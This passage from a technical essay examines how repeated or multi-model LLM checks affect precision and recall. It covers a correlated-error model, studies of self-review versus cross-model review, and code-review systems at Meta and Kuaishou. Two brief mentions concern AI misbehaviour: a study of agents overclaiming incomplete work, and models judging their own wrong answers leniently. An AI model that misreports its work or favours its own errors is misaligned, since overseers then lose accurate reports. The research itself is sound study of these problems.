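2. The remaining share, 1 − p0, is wrong. A wrong item passes all k checks with probability α^k. The average of α^k over all wrong items is m_k, the share of wrong items that pass every check.
3. The items that pass therefore consist of p0 correct ones and (1 − p0)·m_k wrong ones. The correct share of them is

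r_k = p0 ÷ (p0 + (1 − p0)·m_k)

Han calls r_k the reliability of the chain. It is the precision of whatever passes.

If every error had the same α, m_k would be α^k and the formula would give Aksu's result. When α varies, m_k is larger. Take 100 wrong items, 50 easy to catch with an α of 0.1 and 50 hard to catch with an α of 0.5, for an average of 0.3. The first check misses 5 of the easy errors and 25 of the hard ones, which is the 30 that the average predicts. But five sixths of the remaining errors are hard, so the second check misses 13 of the 30 instead of 9. Each check removes mainly the easy errors, so those left for the next check are harder to catch on average.

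Han's main example has p0 = 0.5, an average α of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same wrong item. For two checks, the joint-miss formula from the discussion of blind spots gives m_2 directly:

m_2 = 0.3² + 0.3 × (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.153

Precision after two checks is then 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.153) = 0.867. For longer chains, precision depends on the full distribution of α as well as the average and the correlation. Han uses a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with two parameters, a and b. Its average is a/(a + b), and the correlation between two verdicts is 1/(a + b + 1). Setting the average and the correlation both to 0.3 gives a = 0.7 and b ≈ 1.63.

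After j checks, the next check misses (a + j)/(a + b + j) of the remaining errors. The first check therefore misses 0.7/2.33, or 30%, the second 1.7/3.33, or 51%, and the third 2.7/4.33, or 62%. Multiplying the three shares gives m_3 = 0.095.

| Check | Share of remaining errors that pass it | Errors left of 1,000 | Precision | Precision if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30% | 300 | 0.769 | 0.769 |
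| 2nd | 51% | 153 | 0.867 | 0.917 |
| 3rd | 62% | 95 | 0.913 | 0.974 |
| 5th | 74% | 49 | 0.953 | 0.998 |
| 10th | 86% | 18 | 0.982 | 0.999994 |

The first check removes exactly as many errors as it would if the checks were independent, but extrapolating from it overstates what later checks achieve. After five checks, 4.7% of the accepted items are wrong, about 20 times as many as independence would predict, and after ten checks, about 3,000 times as many. The last five checks reduce the number of errors from 49 to 18, whereas five independent checks would have removed more than 99% of them.

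### Errors that always pass

With the beta distribution, precision still creeps towards 1, because hardly any error has an α of exactly 1. Suppose instead that a share u of the errors passes every time, perhaps because all the checkers hold the same misconception. However many checks there are, m_k cannot fall below u, so precision cannot rise above

p0 ÷ (p0 + (1 − p0)·u)

If half the items on a list are correct and a tenth of the errors always pass, repeated checks cannot raise precision above 0.5 ÷ 0.55, or about 91%. The limit is lower when more of the starting list is wrong. In the earlier list of 60 real reports and 140 false ones, 14 false reports would pass every check, so precision could not exceed 81%.

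The average and the correlation don't determine whether precision has a ceiling. Suppose that 11.4% of errors always pass and every other error has an α of 0.21. The average and the correlation are still both 0.3, and two checks give the same precision of 0.867. But five checks give 0.897 instead of 0.953, and no number of checks gives more than 0.898.

Voting among similar reviewers has a related limit. Aksu shows that the vote share of n reviewers with an average correlation of ρ is only as stable as that of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)·ρ) independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.206 among ten language-model judges, so even their unanimous verdict is worth only about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than five independent ones. In Kohli's experiment, all nine models were wrong on 51 of about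 1,000 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

### When extra checks make the list worse

Real checkers also reject correct items. Han's second example gives each correct item its own probability of passing, averaging 0.67, and treats errors as before. The formula then multiplies p0 by the share of correct items that pass all k checks.

The same numbers apply to an auditor made up of several reviewers who keep a bug report only if all of them accept it. Suppose the proposer's list has 100 real reports and 100 false ones.

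| Reviewers | Real reports left | False reports left | Precision | Precision if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 30 | 69% | 69% |
| 2 | 46 | 15 | 75% | 83% |
| 3 | 33 | 10 | 78% | 92% |
| 5 | 18 | 5 | 79% | 98% |
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 75% | 99.97% |
| 20 | 1 | 0.6 | 62% | almost 100% |

Precision peaks at five reviewers and then falls. The fifth reviewer keeps 75% of the remaining real reports and 74% of the remaining false ones, which still raises precision slightly. The sixth keeps 76% of the real reports and 78% of the false ones, and from then on each reviewer keeps a larger share of the false reports. In a long chain, precision depends mainly on the reports that nearly every reviewer accepts. If these make up a smaller share of the real reports than of the false ones, precision eventually falls, even though each reviewer is better than chance on the original list.

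For a bug list, the loss of recall is the bigger problem, and it starts much earlier. The second reviewer raises precision by six points but deletes about 20 real defects. By the time precision peaks, 82 of the 100 real defects are gone. Han concentrates on precision because a system that rejects a correct answer can generate another and lose only time, but a real defect deleted from a bug list goes unreported.

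How often strict checking rejects correct work depends a good deal on the checker. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had models check a proof as a whole, then in halves and quarters, and reject it if any check found a flaw. Compared with a single check, this lowered the share of correct proofs that GPT-5-mini accepted from 92% to 86%, but raised the share of flawed proofs it caught from about 68% to 84%, so the extra checks were worthwhile in this case.

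Some of those lost proofs were actually incorrect. The researchers read 20 proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected but the benchmark called correct. In ten, the model had found a serious error that the human graders had overlooked, and only four of its objections were baseless. For the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless.

These calculations don't cover defects that nobody proposed. Both p0 and m_k describe items on the list, so the expired discount codes stay missing from it however many reviewers vote. If each reviewer instead searches the whole code change, m_k can stand for the share of defects that all k reviewers miss, which extends the joint-miss formula to more than two reviewers. With an average miss rate of 30% and the distribution in Han's first example, five reviewers together miss about 5% of the defects.

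### Estimating the correlation from two verdicts

A team can estimate the correlation by collecting items it knows to be wrong and having the checker judge each one twice. Let A be the share of all verdicts that accept, and let D be the share of items accepted both times. The joint-miss formula, solved for the correlation, then gives

ρ = (D − A²) ÷ (A·(1 − A))

If the checker accepts 30% of wrong items on each check and accepts 153 of 1,000 wrong items both times, the correlation between its two verdicts, ρ, is (0.153 − 0.09) ÷ 0.21, or 0.3. A second set of items, all correct, would show how often the checker rejects correct work.

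Han tested this on 4,000 simulated errors with a true correlation of 0.30. Two verdicts per error gave an estimate of 0.274, and three or more gave almost exact estimates. A model fitted to eight verdicts per error predicted a precision of 0.954 after five checks, and the true value was 0.953.

The ceiling is much harder to estimate. Han compared a simulation in which a tenth of the errors always pass with one in which that tenth passes each check 97% of the time. The first has a ceiling of 0.91 and the second has none. With five verdicts per error, Han could hardly distinguish the two, because an error with an α of 0.97 still passes all five checks 86% of the time. The difference was clear with 50 verdicts, since such an error passes all 50 only 22% of the time. A team that asks twice learns whether its checks are correlated, but not how much more it could achieve by adding checks.

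The test items must be the proposer's own errors, because the formula uses the distribution of α over the mistakes that will reach the checker, and errors from another source may be far easier to catch. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had GPT-4o mini judge answers to school mathematics problems from models of different sizes. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with half a billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. A team that tested its checker on the small model's errors would underestimate the false acceptance rate for the larger model by a factor of more than four.

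On harder competition problems, GPT-4.1, the stronger checker, accepted only about 5% of a 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers, compared with 42% for GPT-4o mini. But it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected roughly one correct answer in seven. These are average rates from single verdicts, so they do not show how strongly repeated verdicts would correlate.

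### Independence once the item is fixed

Han tested the method only on synthetic data, with verdicts simulated under the model's own assumptions. The results show that the estimates work if verdicts on the same item are independent and have the same probability of acceptance. Whether real verdicts meet these conditions depends on what the repeated checks have in common.

The assumption is most plausible for repeated calls to one model with one prompt, since each call samples its answer separately, but such calls may add very little. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 classified how honestly AI agents had reported incomplete work. Given exactly the same input eight times, it returned the same verdict every time in 705 of 774 cases. This measures consistency, not accuracy. If a checker is as consistent when checking for errors, nearly every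 α is close to 0 or 1, and a second call will usually return the same result as the first.

A shared prompt can break the assumption that checks are independent. Suppose that an item passes 90% of the time under one wording of the instructions and 10% under another, and that a pipeline picks one wording at random for all its checks. The item's average α is 0.5, so two independent checks would both accept it 25% of the time. Because these checks share a wording, they both accept it 41% of the time. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) treats variation between prompts and variation between repeated calls as separate quantities. To estimate the correlation correctly, a team has to vary the prompts in its test exactly as the pipeline does.

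Mixing different models also breaks the assumption, and this can help. One checker might accept every arithmetic error and reject every logical one, while a second does the reverse. If the two kinds are equally common, each checker accepts half of the errors no matter how many times it runs, but using both catches them all. Han's formula cannot represent this pair because it gives each error a single α for all checkers, which rules out negative correlation. Han acknowledges that different model families would need a separate α for each checker.

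Han takes r_k to be the precision of the answers returned by a system that generates answers until one passes, but this fails when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a model always solves half of its tasks and never solves the others, and a single check has an α of 0.3. The formula gives a precision of 0.769, but the actual precision is 0.5, because on every task the model cannot solve, the system keeps trying until a wrong answer passes.

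### Tests on real verdicts

Large differences in difficulty are common. Iyengar (2026) notes in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that a small Llama model almost never solved 44 of 128 mathematics problems. The same paper comes closest to testing Han's approach on real verdicts. Like Han, it gives each answer its own chance of acceptance, but it accepts answers by majority vote instead of requiring them to pass every check.

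Iyengar used verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers by Llama 3.1 70B. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. Going from one vote to nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. These are increases by factors of 1.052 and 1.026, and precision falls when the factor for wrong answers is larger. Nine votes lowered the precision the system could reach on 61% of problems, though the average hardly changed.

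On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine votes reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the attainable precision on 86% of the questions. With 64 candidate answers per question, final accuracy rose by 4.8 percentage points. A forecast that used the same average judge accuracy for every question had predicted a gain of 10 points. Because the judges' accuracy varied with the difficulty of the question, a forecast that used each question's own measured rates was closer, at 4.6 points.

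This supports the idea that the chance of acceptance varies between items, but it does not test whether votes on the same item are independent. Iyengar simulated each vote by drawing one of the eight judges at random, so the votes on a given answer were independent by design.

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, used the rule that every check must accept a proof. One of their tests had 24 errors that mathematicians had identified in AI-written proofs. A single run of an ordinary language-model judge found 54% of them, and further runs added almost nothing. If the runs' misses had been independent, three runs would have found 90%. Errors that nearly always pass would produce this pattern, although 24 errors is a small sample. In a larger test on research papers, about 40% of the 109 known errors escaped all eight runs.

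If two verdicts per item show a high correlation, Han recommends adding a different kind of check instead of repeating the same one. This could be a checker from another model family or an external check such as running the code. The formula does not predict how much this would help, because it assumes interchangeable checkers.

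## Experiments on who should do the second review

Han advises adding a different kind of check but leaves open what should be different. A team can open a new session with the same model, switch to another model, or change what the reviewer sees. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared these options on one set of planted errors.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, it planted five errors in each piece: a false fact, a contradiction, a problem in the intended setting, a passage that readers could misunderstand, and an omission, which Song calls "missing functionality". Ten kinds of reviewer searched every piece three times, for a total of 900 sessions. All ten were proposers, since they searched the whole piece instead of judging a list of findings.

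The table gives averages in percent. The last column gives recall for the 30 planted omissions alone, where Song published it. Some of those figures come from *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), an earlier paper on the same Claude sessions.

| Reviewer | What it sees besides the work | Precision | Recall | F1 | Omissions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | Whole conversation | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 | 20 |
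| Claude, same session, second pass | Conversation and first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 | 14 |
| Claude, new session | Request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 | 13 |
| Claude, new session | Nothing | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | Request | 28.6 | 38.4 | 32.3 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | Nothing | 27.5 | 39.8 | 32.1 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Request | 30.6 | 24.9 | 26.8 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nothing | 29.2 | 29.3 | 29.0 | – |
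| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Request | 35.1 | 20.0 | 24.0 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Nothing | 34.2 | 23.9 | 27.0 | – |

These scores are rough because a program matched findings to planted errors by location, keywords and error type, and nobody checked the matches by hand. A finding on the right line could count even if it described a different problem. The program also counted a correct report of a defect as false if Claude had not planted that defect. The keywords were Korean, so the program may have missed some matches in reviews written in English.

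The records also have problems. Song, the sole author, excluded one of the three runs of same-session review because 92% of its finding descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may never have been model output. The other Claude records contain no raw output either, so nobody can verify them. Song also excluded 14 failed sessions with outside models. GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files in its working directory, but Song has no record of which directory that was. None of its findings mentions the answer files, which is reassuring, but it could still have read them.

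### Same conversation or fresh context

A fresh context made little difference by itself. The new session that saw only the work had an F1 of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for a review in the original conversation, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.26). It would have been significant with the suspicious run included. The first version of *Cross-Context Review* reported an advantage for the new session, but it tested only the first run, in which the new session scored 37.2%. The new session scored 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two runs.

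Only the second pass in the original conversation, at 21.7%, differed significantly from the new session. Song concludes that a second review should take place in a new session. But the prompt for the second pass told Claude to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before. A reviewer that follows this instruction leaves out errors it has already reported, so a low score would be unsurprising even if the original conversation did no harm.

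Extra rounds of review have a similar problem. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), reviewers could exchange questions and answers with the author and then review again. Recall rose by 8 percentage points, but false reports rose by 62%, and F1 fell from 0.376 to 0.303 in the best of these designs. Song takes this as a reason to stop after one round. But if a good auditor checks the proposer's reports, the extra recall might be worth the extra false reports. Part of the drop may also reflect a lucky baseline, since the single-round score of 0.376 was close to the new session's best run in the other experiment and far above its other two runs.

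Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested the idea behind a fresh context more directly. Tsui placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The result is a measure of how much of the model's ability to correct an error disappears when the error appears in its own reply:

Blind spot = 1 − (recovery rate for errors in its own reply ÷ recovery rate for errors in the user's message)

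The blind spot, which is the relative drop in a model's recovery rate when an error is in its own reply instead of a user's message, averaged 64.5% across 14 models that do not reason before they answer. At that rate, a model that recovers from 60% of the errors in a user's message recovers from only about 21% of the same errors in its own reply. Starting a new session is one remedy. Another is adding the word "Wait" after the error, which reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

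The effect was much smaller for natural mistakes. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as someone else's text. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Models know how to correct most inserted errors, but many natural errors probably come from gaps in a model's knowledge, and a new session has the same gaps.

In Song's experiment, Claude planted the errors deliberately, so they weren't necessarily the kind Claude tends to miss. With unintentional errors, a reviewer from another model might have a larger advantage than Song found.

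### Hiding the request and the earlier findings

Hiding the original request might keep a reviewer from checking only what the request mentions, but it would also remove the standard for deciding what is missing.

In Song's data, all four models had higher recall without the request. The gain was 5.3 percentage points for Claude in a new session, 4.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.4 for GPT-5.4. Song did not test these differences for significance. They fit the idea that the request narrows a reviewer's attention, although GPT-5.4, the strongest reviewer, gained little.

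Only the two Claude rows allow a comparison for omissions. Claude found 13% of omissions with the request and 19% without it, or about 12 and 17 detections in 90 attempts each. These results show no sign that hiding the request makes omissions harder to find, but the evidence is limited. Claude also found fewer errors of every other type when it had the request, so the difference is not specific to omissions. The review in the original conversation, where the request was visible, found 20% of omissions.

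The comparison also depends on what was missing, and Song gives no example of a planted omission. A reviewer would not need the request to notice that a function lacked error handling any programmer would expect. Hiding the request should hurt the review when only the request shows that something belongs, as with a shop's particular rule about expiry dates. To measure that effect, a researcher would have to plant both kinds of omission and compare the same reviewer with and without the request.

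A team can avoid both risks by having one session read the request and list what the work should contain before seeing the work, then having another session check each item. This procedure improved the detection of missing facts in Fox and colleagues' clinical notes. It keeps the standard and prevents the finished work from influencing the list.

An auditor has a different problem, because it must see a finding to judge it. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) includes a small pilot of this arrangement. One Claude session reviewed three of the 30 pieces and produced 15 findings. A second session saw the findings with the reasoning behind them and confirmed all 15, and a third accepted all 15 confirmations. The F1 of 0.329 implies that only about five of the findings matched a planted error. Some of the others may have been real defects that nobody planted, but the audit removed no findings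 and so did not improve on the first review.

Song blames exposure to earlier conclusions and says that withholding information is necessary for effective checking. The pilot covered only one model and three pieces of work, which is far too little to support that claim. It also had no comparison group in which the auditor saw the claims without the reasoning. In the October paper, Song declines to rely on the conclusions of any of the three earlier reports. Withholding the proposer's arguments from the auditor is still an easy precaution, as long as the auditor can look at the work itself.

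### When a model audits its own errors

The medical-image study by Jin and colleagues offers much stronger evidence on auditing because it holds the wrong answers fixed and changes only the judge. The researchers collected 20,394 wrong answers that six models had given to questions from five datasets. Each model then judged all of these answers without being told which model had written each one. This produced 122,364 verdicts, and any verdict that accepted an answer was wrong.

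The table gives each judge's odds ratio, adjusted for the judge's leniency and the persuasiveness of the errors. If a judge would accept half of other models' wrong answers, an odds ratio of 2.32 means that it would accept about 70% of its own comparable wrong answers, and a ratio of 8.53 means about 90%.

| Judge | Odds ratio for accepting its own errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 2.06 to 2.62 |
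| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 2.11 to 2.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 2.81 to 3.58 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 3.63 to 5.25 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 4.68 to 6.19 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 7.37 to 9.87 |

Part of this is favouritism towards familiar-looking answers, right or wrong. In another test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the judges also preferred their own correct ones. On average, the preference was 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong answers (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0), so shared errors probably explain some of the effect. The difference was not significant for any single judge after correction.

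Judges from other model families do better on other kinds of task too. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models check answers to mathematics, logic and knowledge questions. They measured how much the share of correct answers rose after removing the answers the checker rejected. The rise was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when the checker came from another family. It was also smaller when the two models' answers were more alike.

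Stronger models gained less from checking themselves and were more useful for checking models from other families. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because many reasoning models already check their work as they solve a problem, so a separate self-check repeats what they have done. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers but only 1% to 2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

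### Adding a reviewer from another model

Song's experiment concerns the other use of independence, merging the findings of two proposers. In the first run, a new Claude session found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with neither seeing the request. They had 35 in common, so the merged list covered 85, or 56.7%. A merged list from two Claude sessions covered 64, or 42.7%. The difference of 14 percentage points was significant (95% interval 6.7 to 22.0).

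GPT-5.4 was also a stronger reviewer than the second Claude session, so this gain cannot simply be credited to pairing different models. The second Claude session came from one of two weaker runs, which had matched 37 and 29 errors. The joint-miss formula can roughly separate the two effects. Claude's misses had a correlation of 0.31 with GPT-5.4's, and the correlation between the two Claude sessions' misses was 0.36 or 0.49, depending on which run supplied the second session. If GPT-5.4 had been as closely correlated with the first session as the second Claude session was, it would have raised coverage to between 52% and 56%. By this estimate, the second reviewer's strength accounts for at least 10 of the 14 points.

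A comparison with two GPT-5.4 reviews gave a similar result. On the 29 pieces without a failed session, the two GPT-5.4 reviews covered 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair covered 82, a gain of about four percentage points that was not statistically significant. Song therefore does not claim to have separated the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a stronger reviewer. A better test would use two outside reviewers of equal strength, one from the same model family as the model that wrote the piece and one from a different family.

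Some evidence still suggests that a different model finds different errors. On average, two Claude sessions both found 52% of the planted errors that either found. This overlap was 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4, and 37% for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was 60% between Claude's new-session and same-session reviews, so changing the context did not noticeably change which errors Claude found. These percentages are hard to interpret, however, because overlap is also lower when one reviewer is stronger than the other.

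The advantage may depend on the material. On the tutorials, all six outside conditions had a higher F1 than all four Claude conditions. On code, Claude's new session had the highest F1 (40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request) because its precision was higher. GPT-5.4 had slightly higher recall, which matters more for a proposer if an auditor will remove the false reports. When Song repeated the comparison of pairs on public data from the ReaLMistake benchmark, the mixed pair found only 0.5 percentage points more errors than two same-model reviews, and the interval included zero.

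Outside reviewers also introduce mistakes. By an unvalidated keyword count, 9.4% of their false reports came from gaps or biases in the reviewer's own knowledge, and most of those were wrong claims that some tool or feature did not exist. An auditor from the same model as the outside reviewer might well accept such a report. A third model adds little recall to offset such mistakes. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro raised coverage of the planted errors only from 56.7% to 58.0%, leaving about 42% that none of the three models caught.

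The strength of the model that did the work also matters. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers. On mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The two Qwen models may share errors, but nearly every judge showed the same trend. Weak models often contradict themselves or make visible slips, while strong ones tend to carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent solution.

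This agrees with Rajput and colleagues' finding that a checker accepted far more errors from a larger model. It also means that a team's old measurements no longer apply once it upgrades the model that writes the work. A stronger judge only partly solves the problem. When strong models wrote the answers, using GPT-4o as the judge improved the results little more than using the small Qwen2.5-7B did.

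### How independent the strongest models are

When several models judge someone else's work, using models from different companies may add little independence. Kohli's nine models had an average error correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes under the formula for voting among similar reviewers. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%.

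Pairs from the same family had a correlation only about 0.05 higher than pairs from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and some sentence pairs were ambiguous. That inflates the shared errors but doesn't fully explain them, since the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

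Models' errors appear to become more correlated as the models improve. Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Song reports that on one leaderboard, two models that both erred gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed among three wrong options. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Goel and colleagues also found in 2025 that errors become more similar as models become more capable.

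That paper reports the same pattern in much newer models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses in 91% to 93% of cases, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Errors by leading models from different companies were about as correlated as errors by three Gemini models. The correlation between the errors of a leading model and those of a small open-weight model was 0.07.

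Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But a vote of all eleven was right in 91.5% of cases, while a vote of only the three strongest was right in 93.3%. Choosing a reviewer only for its independence can easily lead to a weak one, because weak models often make errors that no strong model makes.

These results seem to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that checkers from other families work better, but the two findings probably measure different things. A checker from another family avoids the leniency that Jin and colleagues saw when a model judged itself. That leniency doesn't arise when two models judge text that neither wrote, and both may fail on the same difficult cases even if different companies built them.

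### Giving the reviewer new evidence

If two good models fail on the same cases, the next option is to change what the reviewer knows. Jin and colleagues tried several ways of doing this without changing the model. One was to hide the proposed answer, have the model solve the question again and compare the two answers. When the model re-solved the questions behind 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% of its new solutions were correct. This check worked worse than asking the model whether its answer was right, because the model usually repeated its error and counted the agreement as confirmation. With this method, it accepted between 83% and 95% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

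Pointing to the relevant part of the image did not reliably help either. To help, the information had to settle the question. In one test, models judged statements that placed a marked region in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. They were correct in 48% of attempts without help, 44% when also given the region's position along the axis the statement was not about, and 57% when given its position along the axis the statement was about.

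The researchers built a three-step check on this principle, which they call MirageCheck. It starts when a model has accepted its own answer.

1. The model solves the question again without seeing that answer. If the first answer places a shadow in the left lung and the second in the right, the model turns the disagreement into a neutral question: on which side is the shadow?
2. A new session answers this question from the image, without seeing either proposed answer.
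3. Another session sees the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, and decides which one the observation supports. The original answer survives only if it wins.

Averaged over all models and datasets, an ordinary self-check kept about 84% of correct answers and let through 73% of wrong ones. MirageCheck kept 62% and let through 40%. The ratio of these two rates, k/f in the 100-defect example, rose from 1.15 to 1.57. This is an improvement, but MirageCheck is still a poor auditor and rejects more than a third of correct answers. When models revised their answers over five rounds, ordinary self-checks lowered accuracy from 41.2% to 38.6%, while MirageCheck left it at 41.3%, preventing the damage without correcting many errors. The models were small, and stronger ones might make better observations.

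A fresh session of the same model would help catch the missing expiry check mainly if the omission was an oversight rather than a gap in the model's knowledge. Another model might check expiry dates even if the first never does, and a stronger one is more likely to. Running the checkout with an expired code would show the defect whichever model read the result, but someone first has to think of that test or find the expiry rule in the request.

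## Code review with a collector and a validator measured separately

The auditor in Song's pilot accepted all 15 findings it reviewed, whereas one in use at Meta rejects most of the findings it reviews. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (Wong, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes the Meta system, which comments on code changes for more than 5,000 of the company's engineers. Its proposer, the "issue collector", lists possible problems, and its auditor, the "issue validator", scores each one from 0 to 10. The system then uses a minimum score and hand-written rules to select the comments engineers see. It looks mainly for poor maintainability, such as duplicated logic, unclear names and missing documentation.

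### How Meta trained the two models

Both models started as Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model. The validator was trained on feedback about 1,500 or so code changes from engineers who tried an early version of the collector. They gave each reported issue a thumbs up or down and wrote a short criticism of it. Another Llama model removed the weak criticisms and rewrote the rest, and the validator learned to write criticisms like these.

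The collector's training had two steps:

1. Meta gathered about 6,000 code changes with comments from human reviewers. A Llama model discarded unhelpful comments and rewrote the others as explanations of specific issues. The collector learned to reproduce these explanations for the 5,000 changes that remained.
2. The collector then wrote ten reviews of each change, and the validator's model scored every issue in them. When two reviews raised the same type of issue but received clearly different scores, the two issues became a training pair. Training on 8,400 such pairs made the higher-scoring kind of issue more likely and the lower-scoring kind less likely.

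The validator thus trained on the kind of mistakes it would later have to catch. But the collector then learned to report issues that the validator's model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. That probably makes some false reports harder for the validator to catch, though Wong and colleagues did not measure this.

The validator's model was not very accurate by itself. On 100 reviews that engineers had liked and 100 that they had disliked, it judged 62% correctly, compared with 56% for the untrained Llama model and 50% for guessing.

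### Precision and recall at each stage

Wong and colleagues tested the stages on about 80 code changes. They do not give the number of reports left after filtering, but their other figures imply a reference list of about 192 issues. The two approximate counts below come from that total.

| System | Reports | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama 3.1 70B | 138 | 11.28% | 8.14% |
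| Trained collector | 131 | 13.48% | 9.25% |
| Trained collector, validator and rules | about 3 | 78.20% | 1.20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as collector | 193 | 30.43% | 30.58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as collector and validator, with rules | about 43 | 51.63% | 11.45% |

The trained validator and the rules raised precision almost sixfold but deleted 87% of the correct issues the collector had found. About 18 of the collector's 131 reports matched the reference list. After the audit, about three reports remained for all 80 code changes, and two of them matched. The precision of 78.20% is therefore based on only a few reports per test run.

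With the off-the-shelf Claude model in both roles, the audit deleted 63% of the correct issues. Wong and colleagues attribute this pair's lower precision to the validator, because Claude had not learned from Meta's engineers what counts as a valid issue. They may be right, but the two pairs also had different collectors, and the Claude pair let through about 14 times as many reports. A stricter minimum score might also have raised its precision. Pairing Claude's collector with the trained validator would have tested their explanation better.

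The rules and the minimum score probably produced much of the second stage's improvement. A judge that is right 62% of the time on both good and bad reports multiplies the odds that a report is correct by 1.6, while the whole second stage multiplied them by 23. Wong and colleagues measured the validator and the rules only in combination, so how much each contributed is unknown.

### How Meta estimated recall

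GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed 200 code changes to build the reference list. At least two engineers then checked each proposed issue, and only those they agreed on were kept. This left two to four issues in each of about 80 changes. A report counted as correct if it had the same issue type as an entry on the list and a small Llama model judged that the explanations matched.

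Recall was measured only against issues that at least one of the three models had raised, because the engineers were not asked to look for others. The method also puts the Llama collector at a disadvantage, because a real issue that only Llama noticed counts as false. The engineers could see which model had proposed each issue, and Wong and colleagues suspect that this favoured Claude.

The low recall was partly deliberate, because Meta's engineers wanted valid comments and did not mind if the system missed some problems. About 60% of their weekly votes on the comments are positive. ByteDance made the same choice for a similar system with over 12,000 weekly users. One model checks code against 219 rules, and a second accepts or rejects each finding. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *BitsAI-CR* that the system reaches a precision of 75.0%. They had tried training the first model to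 make fewer false reports, but it did not improve enough. They put precision first because developers who receive many comments tend to ignore them all, and because counting every missed defect would take too much human work. That reasoning suits style advice better than serious bugs, where missing even one can do a lot of damage.

### Serious faults at Kuaishou

A system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou looks for such bugs. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, tested it on the merge requests (proposed sets of code changes) that had introduced 45 faults, all of which had caused the company losses. Recall is easier to interpret here than at Meta because no model had chosen the faults.

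The system first selects how much surrounding code to show the reviewers, a step called slicing. The researchers compared four versions. The narrowest shows only the changed lines, and the second shows the whole function around them. A third, "Left Flow", adds the code that sets the affected variables, and "Full Flow" also traces the values and functions that the change uses. With the largest Llama 3.1 model, a single reviewer found 23.7%, 31.9%, 37.0% and 39.3% of the faults respectively. With each version, reviewers also tended to find some faults that they missed with the others, so showing them different slices might raise recall.

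Three reviewers read each slice and rate their own comments from 1 to 7 on whether the comment is a nitpick, whether the problem is real, and how serious it is. The system drops comments with a low rating on either of the first two questions and keeps each reviewer's five most serious ones. A "meta-reviewer" merges the three lists and removes anything that only one reviewer raised. A validator then returns to the code and rates the remaining comments again.

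Lu and colleagues measured the effect of these steps. The table gives their results for Left Flow, with the largest Llama model in every role.

| Stage | Faults found | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
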